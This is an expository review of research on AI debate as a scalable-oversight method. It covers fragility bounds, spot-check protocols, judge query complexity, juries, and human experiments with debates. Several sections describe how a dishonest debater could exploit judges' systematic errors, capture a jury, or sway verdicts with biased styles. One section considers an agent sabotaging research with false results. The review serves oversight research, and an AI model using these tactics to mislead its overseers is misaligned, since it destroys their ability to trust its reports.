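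An argument with one fragile level can still be feasible to check, because the work multiplies from level to level. Four levels with a *ρ* of 4 and one with a *ρ* of 99 give 4⁴ × 99, or 25,344, about 25 times the work for five levels with a *ρ* of 4. The published protocol would reject this argument if it limited *ρ* to 4 at every level, but the same proof would allow a limit on the product instead.

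A low *ρ* doesn't guarantee that the protocol saves work, though. In the earlier bridge argument, each claim depended on two others both being true. Its *ρ* is only 2, but ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is also the number of claims at the bottom. The protocol would accept the argument but save no work. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes makes the general point that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the debate yields evidence about which debater is dishonest.

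### Why other protocols can't do much better

The lower bound of Li and colleagues applies even to a very powerful checker, which combines the judge with an honest critic, has access to the entire tree of sub-claims and can question the proposer indefinitely. Its only restriction is that it can consult human judgment on at most *m* of the final questions.

Suppose human judgment on the final questions supports the conclusion in one world, but in another it differs on a small set of those questions, just enough to make the conclusion false. The proposer says the same things in both worlds, so the checker can't tell them apart until it asks a question in that set. If every split has fragility *ρ* or more, there is always such a set that a checker asking *m* questions will hit with probability at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. To be right at least 95 percent of the time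 in both worlds, the checker must therefore ask at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* questions. For *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 922 questions, while the protocol uses about 3,070.

Fragility always creates a lot of work for someone, but these questions need not all go to the human judge. The bound counts the critic's consultations as well as the judge's. The theory gives the debaters access to the same human judgments, but in practice they would have to predict them. A critic that predicted well could run the 3,070 debates by itself and show the judge only one in which it expected the proposer to be wrong. This would not hurt an honest proposer, because all its final answers would be right. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate also needs only one human answer, but the debaters must then work through all 99⁵ questions.

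The proof assumes that the final questions are all different. Real arguments often rely on the same fact several times, so they may take less work to check than their *ρ* suggests. For example, if the 99 sub-claims of a conjunction all came down to the same question, one answer would settle them. The bound also applies to one particular tree of sub-claims, and a proposer may find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion. Finally, the proof assumes that human judgment gives a fixed, correct answer to each question. This assumption is demanding when a false claim may lose only one debate in 1,024. A judge who made random mistakes on 1 percent of the final questions would reject honest proposers about ten times that often.

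### Honest arguments that are fragile

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true under the agreed rule, but an honest proposer loses under any limit below 50. Raising the limit would let the argument through, but would require the additional checking shown in the table. Similarly, a sample of ballots can confirm a landslide election win, but confirming a one-vote win requires a full recount.

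The limit can even reward exaggeration. A proposer that falsely said 66 papers supported the claim would pass the fragility test, and the critic would pick one of the 16 false answers only about a quarter of the time. After four more levels, the chance of getting caught could fall to about one in 1,000, whereas the honest version of the argument loses every time. Repeating the debate thousands of times would catch the exaggeration, but training a model on one debate per question would teach it to overstate its evidence. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for proposers that have a stable argument.

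Mathematical proofs usually need every step, and Barnes commented in 2025 that such arguments were "out" under the stability condition of the time. Under the newer measure, a short proof is practical to check, because one level with 99 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 99. A proof whose steps each need a long proof of their own soon becomes impractical to check.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction as natural. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that rests on imprecise human judgments if a change in any one of them would overturn it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the same defense. The arithmetic supports them. If each of 99 judgments is 99 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all 99 are right is only 37 percent. With 66 supporting papers and a majority rule, 17 errors would have to occur together to overturn the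 conclusion.

This is a good reason to doubt the conclusion of a fragile argument, but the conclusion may still be important. Whether a program is secure may depend on every part that an attacker can reach, and a majority vote over those parts can't settle it. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), most practical computations will have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might begin by spelling out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could invalidate everything that follows. The agenda suggests looking for a weaker condition that would protect against deliberate errors, since accidental ones are expected to do less damage.

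It is an empirical question how often honest debaters lack a stable argument. They need only one, and training should push them towards finding it. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the earlier experiments with people plausibly had stable arguments available but relied too little on independent lines of evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposes a test in which debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

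### Adding redundancy

The obvious remedy for fragility is more evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever people can support its basic claims with enough independent evidence. The method comes from John von Neumann's work on error correction by majority vote. Their proof used the 2025 definition of stability, which the paper has since replaced. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

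Redundancy of this kind protects an honest argument against random mistakes by its judges, but it is much less useful against a liar who chooses where to lie. Suppose a conclusion needs 99 true steps, and nine people vote on each. To pass off one false step, a dishonest proposer has to misreport five of the 891 votes, so a random check of one vote finds a false report with probability 5/891, or about one in 178. Without the extra votes, a random check of one step would find the false step with probability one in 99. The extra votes make the lie harder to find, because the conclusion still depends on every step. Redundancy lowers *ρ* only if it changes how the conclusion depends on the steps, so that the argument still holds when several of them fail.

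Judges can also find it difficult to tell whether evidence is independent. UK AISI warns that an AI system might supply many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. It also warns that human judges share biases, so a second opinion may repeat the error in the first.

### Spot checks with a single prover

Chen and colleagues remove the opponent. In their main protocol for imprecise judgments, one prover carries out the whole computation and records every question it puts to human judgment, along with the answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record so it can't change the record later. It then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion, without showing the verifier the whole record. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them and checks those answers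 with people.

The method requires a *robust* computation, one whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction *ε* of the answers are wrong. If a prover's result is false, more than that fraction of the recorded answers must be wrong. The verifier checks 2/*ε* answers, which is 200 if *ε* is 1 percent. A record with more than 1 percent of its answers wrong would pass all 200 checks at most about 13 percent of the time, and 600 checks would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. The verifier needs the same number of checks whether the record has ten thousand answers or ten billion.

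*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a single prover cannot give a verifier a substantial shortcut for every computation that consults a random function. For some computations of *t* steps, the verifier must make a number of queries that grows in proportion to *t*, even if the two can interact and the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain this much as one would for debate, saying that the verifier has to check every answer if the result depends on every answer being right, as it does in a fragile computation.

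One of the paper's motivating examples, a language model that writes a long legal contract, has this problem. A person would have to confirm that every passage is correct. If one passage in a thousand is wrong, 200 random checks have only a 20 percent chance of finding it. Spot checks could establish that few passages are wrong, but this may not satisfy the client.

For arguments that are not fragile, debate and the single-prover approach suit different cases. Suppose a conclusion requires one key measurement and a majority of 99 studies, 66 of which support it. One wrong answer about the measurement would reverse the result, so the computation is not robust, and uniform spot checks would examine the measurement only once in 100 draws on average. The computation's *ρ* is about 5, because the critic in a debate can give the measurement extra weight and pick it a fifth of the time. However,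 the single-prover approach doesn't need an equally capable opponent.

The prover needs a full description of the computation before it starts, whereas a debater can break the problem down as it goes. The prover must also do all the work, including answering every question in the record. The guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have another version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and more of the verifier's time. They leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to describe as a computation, which would include much of the work people want scalable oversight for.

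### Judgment with more structure

The lower bound of Li and colleagues depends on one answer being able to change while all the others stay the same. If the answers follow a strict pattern, a false one is much harder to hide. Two different straight lines share at most one point, so checking a random point will almost certainly tell them apart. Polynomials of higher degree can cross more often, but their degree limits how many times.

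Chen and colleagues use this property in a second protocol, for sources of answers that a low-degree polynomial can represent. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, commits to both, and proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier then picks a random point, queries the source once, and compares the result with the answer polynomial. If even one recorded answer is false, the two will disagree at nearly every point, so one query is enough however fragile the argument is. For a million questions, a source of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the error is below 10⁻³⁰, apart from the risk that the prover breaks the cryptography.

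But the random point will almost never correspond to a real question. A person can't answer there, though a database can, because a standard construction extends any database to a polynomial. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that such methods will work for human judgment, because using them would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgment. They hope that a milder departure from the black-box assumption might help. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a step towards handling any source that a simple machine learning model could learn. A simple enough model of human judgment could answer at points where people can't, but the verifier would then be checking the argument against the model, including any mistakes it makes about people.

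## How little the judge can read and how reliable the judge must be

The number of questions that go to human judgment doesn't measure how much of the debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that this amount can be very small, often a few dozen bits of a transcript that may be millions of bits long. But the verdict then depends on the judge getting those bits right, and the debaters choose which bits the judge reads.

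### Debate query complexity

The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The judge can read bits from the question or the transcript, and can choose each one based on what it has already read.

The simplest result concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. In cross-examination, the proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its stated output and its two inputs, which take at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads at most 23 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds one more.

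A second method suits shallow circuits. The debaters start at the final output and take turns naming an input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one more bit than the circuit has layers, so a circuit 20 layers deep requires reading 21 bits. Its transcript is 20 bits long instead of a million or more. But if the gates form one long chain, the judge has to read a bit for every gate.

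The main theorem covers every problem that debate can settle with an efficient judge. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then use cross-examination on the computation the judge would have run to reach its verdict. This shifts most of the judging to the debaters, so the judge reads at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question.

For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20. This is the minimum for any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question, because the places where a judge reading only 19 bits could ever look are too few to cover the whole question. The upper limit depends on the judge's own computation, and is 63 bits if that takes *n*³ gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. A judge that picks where to look at random, and may be wrong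 up to a third of the time, can read at most about three fewer bits.

Nobody has shown that any efficiently solvable problem requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. A proof that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits for such a problem would imply that circuits solving it need at least 8*n* gates. The best such bound proven so far for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

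These results leave out the debaters' work. In the first example, the proposer writes out a million values, and the critic has to know which one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited.

The results also don't account for how hard each judgment is. Anyone can check that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 should not have output 1. If the disputed step is whether a medical study has a serious flaw, the judge may read only a few bits to find the step and then spend a week judging it. In doubly-efficient debate, the single disputed step can take millions of human judgments when people disagree. The paper also leaves open how such judgments would affect how much the judge must read.

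### Errors a debater can aim for

A judge who reads only one step and misjudges it has no other steps to use to correct the mistake. How much this matters depends on how the debate arrives at that step.

Suppose a judge is right on 99 percent of all possible final questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. If the debate ends on a random question, the verdict is wrong 1 percent of the time. Now suppose a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 questions and needs only one that the judge gets wrong. On average the judge is wrong on ten of them, and the chance that the judge is right on all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

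This illustrative calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent across questions, that the debater knows or can learn where they are, and that the opponent can't steer the debate away from them. Under these assumptions, a judge with a 95 percent chance of getting all 1,000 questions right could be wrong on only about one question in 19,500. Real errors probably cluster by subject, in which case many arguments would contain no question the judge gets wrong, but a debater that found one such question would have found several.

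Either side can exploit such errors in cross-examination. A dishonest proposer can put its one false step where the judge will approve it, and the honest critic then loses despite pointing to that step. A dishonest critic can attack a true step that the judge will wrongly reject, and an honest argument with 1,000 steps would contain about ten such steps. The honest proposer could reword them only if it knew which ones they were.

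Asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. Repetition doesn't help if the judge holds a false belief, because the judge will give the same wrong answer each time. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, lists sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

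### What a jury can correct

Different people have different false beliefs, so a jury might catch errors that a single judge would repeat. Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical argument for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also expect a majority vote to preserve any error that most jurors share, however large the jury. Carro, Mester and colleagues describe the argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

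The table shows how much this matters for the thousand reachable questions. It assumes that each juror is wrong on 1 percent of questions and that the majority decides. The last column also assumes that a tenth of each juror's errors are misconceptions that the whole jury shares.

| Jurors | Chance of at least one wrong verdict among 1,000 questions, independent errors | The same, with a tenth of errors shared |
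|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 26% | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | 63% |

Five jurors nearly solve the problem if their errors are independent, but if those errors have a small shared component, the chance of a usable error never falls below 63 percent, even with a thousand jurors.

*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a general formula. If *K* judges each have an error rate of *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *c*, the variance of their combined error is

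*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*c*] / *K*.

If nine judges' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is a ninth of a single judge's. At a correlation of 0.5 it is still five-ninths, and at 1 the extra judges make no difference. The best models in that test shared most of their mistakes, so juries drawn from them did about as well as the best single model.

According to *When consensus acquits*, the standard treatment of juries since Condorcet in 1785 assumes that jurors' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, so more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt. This may not hold if someone can capture the jurors. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where by tradition a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. A debater trained to win over a jury could capture it. If the debater finds a bias that all the jurors share, it may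 get a unanimous verdict, which would look like the most reliable kind.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave several design questions open, including whether jurors should deliberate before voting, how much a confident vote should count, and whether to mix people with AI systems. They also consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could reach. A jury could have high average accuracy on a fixed set of questions and still be easy for a trained debater to beat.

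### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes changing the rules of debate so that it can tolerate some systematic human errors. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may overrule human answers during the debate, as long as it would do so on no more than a fraction *ε* of all questions.

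An honest critic can use this power to correct the judge's real mistakes, and a dishonest one can use it to invent mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. The single-prover protocol of Chen, Kalai and Xi requires similar robustness, but to errors in a fraction of the answers in one computation rather than a fraction of all the questions that people might face.

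That makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose there are a million possible questions and *ε* is 1 percent, so the critic may overrule 10,000 answers. A proposer whose claim rests on 99 published papers would lose even if all 99 supported it, because the critic could overrule the answers about all of them. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the proposal, using the example of whether a given computer program ever stops. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of all such answers, so the critic can overrule them all.

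Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose *ε* for questions that have no known answers. Irving suggested that teams with more time and expertise could answer some of the questions again, to estimate how often the first answers were wrong. Alternatively, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that the second option "isn't amazing". This method sets the safety margin by how much usefulness developers are willing to lose, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

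People's measured accuracy also depends on which questions are counted. They might correctly answer 99 percent of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them very different ones. Out of a million normal questions, people would get 10,000 wrong, and every debate could end on one of those. Researchers can run the trained debaters to see which questions the debates produce, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions well, and the questions may change as training continues.

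The critic also needs a way to commit to the answers it would overrule without listing them all, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking the copy about each question separately. The judge can then sample questions to check that the copy doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have worked out most of its strategy before the debate began, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

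Some errors would remain no matter how the debate was changed. Irving describes debate elsewhere as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation that would otherwise consult people on every branch. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give unsafe answers, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same ones.

### What the safety case needs from the judge

Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might argue that debate has made a particular system safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims:

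1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The second claim depends most on the judge. If a debater can win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, doing well at debate is no longer evidence of honesty. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, because the fourth claim allows for some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few errors are acceptable and continued training can correct them. They think internal alignment research by a system that isn't extremely superhuman qualifies, provided the company has secured the environment the agent works in.

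But a low error rate is reassuring only if the errors are spread out. An agent that is wrong about one experiment in a hundred may do little harm if its mistakes are scattered, but it could do a lot if they all favored the conclusion that a new safety method works. Errors could plausibly lean this way, since Irving notes that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research. Continued training would not correct this bias if the same optimistic people judged the new debates.

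### Reading the whole transcript

When a judge considers the entire argument, misjudging one step is less likely to make the decision wrong. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes such a design, developed by researchers at Anthropic and New York University. Two debaters argue for assigned answers in one continuous dialogue, and the judge weighs everything they have said. The debaters don't have to split claims into parts or narrow the dispute to one crucial point.

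The researchers expect this design to be less brittle, but they accept that some questions will become "extremely expensive to resolve" and that others may be impossible to resolve. A judge who spent one minute on each step of a million-step argument would need almost nine years of full-time work, whereas under cross-examination the judge would read 23 bits.

If neither side makes a complete and convincing case, the judge can leave the debate undecided. An obfuscated argument then no longer wins just because the critic can't find its flaw. But a true argument that is too long for the judge to follow doesn't win either, so the design leaves some questions undecided that cross-examination could settle.

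The design deals with systematic errors by training the judge on questions whose answers the researchers know. In a first test, the judge was a language model that couldn't see the passage the questions were about. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. Each debater wrote only one statement, without seeing the other's, so the test didn't involve the long transcripts that would make this design expensive. This training can also correct only the errors that show up on questions with known answers, but people want to use debate for questions whose answers they don't know.

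Debaters can also reduce how much the judge has to take on trust. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version of debate in which they support factual claims with evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. Running the code shows whether it works, but someone still has to decide whether the result supports the claim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

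A judge could make several small checks instead of checking only one step or reading the whole transcript. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes this approach for a person who questions a single model and may make mistakes. The person accepts a claim only if it passes every check, so each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected.

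Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a human judge correctly passes a true claim 99 percent of the time. A false claim then has a 3 percent chance of passing five checks in a row, and a true claim has a 95 percent chance. With 20 checks, the false claim's chance drops to about one in a million, but the true claim's also falls, to 82 percent. If fatigue lowers the judge's reliability to 95 percent per check, a true claim survives 20 checks only 36 percent of the time.

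Small checks can still be better than one large one, because people make fewer mistakes on easier tasks. Someone reviewing a conference schedule can pick one of its requirements at random and compare two entries, which takes much less concentration than looking for conflicts in the whole schedule. The guarantee needs a limit on how often a false claim passes a check that holds whatever the model says and wherever it has led the conversation. The random choice provides such a limit for the schedule, but an average accuracy of 99 percent doesn't provide one for a judge whose blind spots a debater can find and steer towards.

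## What human judges understand and what sways them

People can follow both sides of a debate and still pick the wrong one. In the experiments so far, judges seldom found the arguments too hard to follow. They more often erred because they hadn't seen the decisive evidence or because the wrong side's case fitted what they already believed.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first experiments found that debate did not help human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science fiction stories. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, and they did best when they saw only the passages the writers had selected as evidence, without the arguments. The writers had not replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and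 colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the selected passages alone and 72.2 percent with the arguments and counter-arguments as well, a difference that was not significant.

Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, mostly students from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose, which software marked as genuine. They were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies, so in this case higher accuracy did not require more work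 from the judge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and kept each transcript under 900 words. Human judges were 88 percent accurate with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

Michael and colleagues also read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and coded the causes of the error, sometimes more than one per session. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts of each kind, so each session makes up about 4 percent of its kind.

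| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
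| Arguments were hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Only one of the debates that went wrong was too confusing to follow. The most common problem was that the honest debater had left out something useful. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from the correct side were the most common cause of error. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes, but a more skilled dishonest debater should also be better at exploiting false intuitions. The coders who classified the errors knew the right answer, so the arguments may have looked clearer to them than they did to the judge.

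These experiments may make debate look more effective than it is. The judges started with almost no information, so any relevant evidence could help them. In 91 percent of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was within five percentage points of 50 percent. Both teams also chose questions on which every careful reader of the story had agreed, so the honest debater nearly always had something to quote.

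The software's guarantee that quotations were genuine also matters because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing. Many disputes about research have no equivalent of a verified quotation. Whether a study's method was sound, for example, may depend on an expert's judgment rather than on anything a debater could quote from the study.

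The debaters' only built-in advantage was that they had read the story. Someone supervising a much more capable AI might have every relevant document and still not understand why one of them matters.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held skeptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

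Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Skeptical judges also gained five points from consultancy, so debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant for them. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, at 64 and 62 percent, so skeptical views about the pandemic had little effect on accuracy for these particular claims. This makes the study a milder test of false beliefs than you would expect from its labels.

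Carro and colleagues ran a harder test with 507 people, using topics most people know little about. Judges first answered a general question about their beliefs, such as whether anyone has built a working supersonic aircraft, then a more specific one. In the main debate experiment, judges whose general belief was false got only 20 percent of the specific questions right at first.

One of these questions was about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and then given up. One side cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Both arguments are easy to follow, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to rely on what the debaters said about it. These debates had no verified quotations,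 and each turn was limited to 100 words.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before it to 57.6 percent after. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate raised accuracy from 20 to 44 percent among judges who held a false general belief.

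With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6 percent is within the margin of error of 50 percent, and the debate group also happened to start with lower accuracy than the consultancy group. The judges' changes of mind are better evidence. After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

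The same pattern appears among the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study. The table shows what share of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, and what share of those who started out wrong ended up right.

| Judges | Right at first, then misled | Wrong at first, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views, debate | 13% | 43% |
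| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did. Debate did better because it misled far fewer of the judges who had been right.

Some of that advantage comes from making half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues found that consultants arguing for the truth persuaded 75 percent of the judges who had disagreed, while consultants arguing for a falsehood got 51 percent of the judges who had disagreed to give up the right answer. Honest consultants corrected more people than debate did, but a judge can't tell in advance which consultants are honest.

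Firmly held mistakes were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, 62 percent of mistaken judges with low confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 33 percent of those with high confidence. It is also unclear whether a debate changes the belief behind a mistake. Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a related one. The readers were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

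### Styles that target a bias

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way a debater argues can win verdicts regardless of the truth. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment:

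- Anchoring ties the argument to facts that the judge has read early on.
- Verbosity uses more words and detail than the argument needs.
- Jargon makes the argument sound professional or technical.
- Fallacies replace sound reasoning with errors such as a false choice between two options.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. This is half the difference between a side's estimated chance of winning when it used the style and when its opponent did. For the side that spoke first, those chances were about 69 and 52 percent. The researchers gave the styles to truthful and false accusers equally often, so average accuracy hardly changed. The effect would still be a problem for training, because the reward would depend partly on style.

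The average wordy or jargon-filled speech may have a smaller effect than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues tested only styles that had already worked on a language model. Before the experiment, they showed each debate to six models and kept a styled debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. This selection makes the test more relevant to training, though, because training also favors arguments that win.

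No single style had a significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the study was too small to rank the styles. The verbose speeches also contained one more supporting reason than the plain ones, so their effect may not have come from style alone.

The comparison with plain debates is weaker still. The first speaker won 71 percent of the verdicts in plain debates and 67 percent when it used one of the styles. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the difference could be chance, and it remains unclear whether a first speaker gains anything by adopting a style.

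Judges understood the stories well enough to say what had happened. Only two of the 400 people who completed the study failed a simple question about the central event. Yet about 52 percent of verdicts were right, hardly better than guessing. In a story about a stolen necklace, some judges reasoned that a colonel in a baggy suit could easily have hidden it in his large pockets. The argument is easy to understand, but heel marks pointed to someone else. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict on this story, 29 were right, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons. In another story, citing physical evidence did not help.

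Judges were also poor at noticing the styles. About 55 percent reported biased arguing when one side had used a targeted style, compared with 49 percent when neither had. Judges who correctly named the side using the style voted for it 48 percent of the time, while everyone else did so 63 percent of the time. They were no better at finding the culprit, perhaps because the side using a manipulative style was telling the truth half the time. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had rejected it.

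Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could also mean that two stories were easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

A false argument doesn't need an obviously manipulative style. Rahman and colleagues had models classify the persuasive strategies in their debates. The most common, presenting conflicting evidence, appeared in about two-thirds of the debates, while emotional appeals were rare. A judge who had learned to distrust flowery or emotional language would have found little to object to, even when the debater was wrong.

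### What a word limit protects and what it costs

Experimenters keep debates short so that people will read them properly. Carro and colleagues chose 100 words per turn to hold their judges' attention, Khan and colleagues allowed 150, and Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters. Shorter turns plausibly improve comprehension, but none of them tested this by comparing different limits with human judges.

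A limit on quotations also restricts how much evidence an honest debater can show. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two debaters together could quote up to 500 characters per round, about 1.8 percent of a typical story. Judges had seen only 3.5 percent of the story on average when they decided. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that debate could work for much larger bodies of evidence. That would depend on whether a few short passages can settle the question. In a dispute over 100 research papers of 50,000 characters each, the same allowance would cover 0.01 percent of the text per round. This might be enough if one paper contains a decisive error, but not if the answer depends on the overall pattern of results.

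More reading time does not necessarily help. In pilot tests for the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. All three limits are short, so the tests provide little evidence about what judges could do with several hours.

Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that puts accuracy and effort on one scale. If a judge ends up giving the right answer probability *p* after choosing to continue *t* times, the score is

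log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Each extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05, so a judge who goes from 80 to 83 percent confidence in the right answer during a round barely breaks even. A judge who gives both answers 50 percent at the start and stops immediately scores −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89, slightly better than that, but consultancy judges averaged −1.24, so by this measure they would have done better to stop immediately. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and it may have encouraged some judges to stop too early, which happened in a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts. A developer would presumably set a lower penalty for an important question.

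### Voting and discussion among several judges

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counted the votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, the figures were 45.8 percent before and 65.3 percent after.

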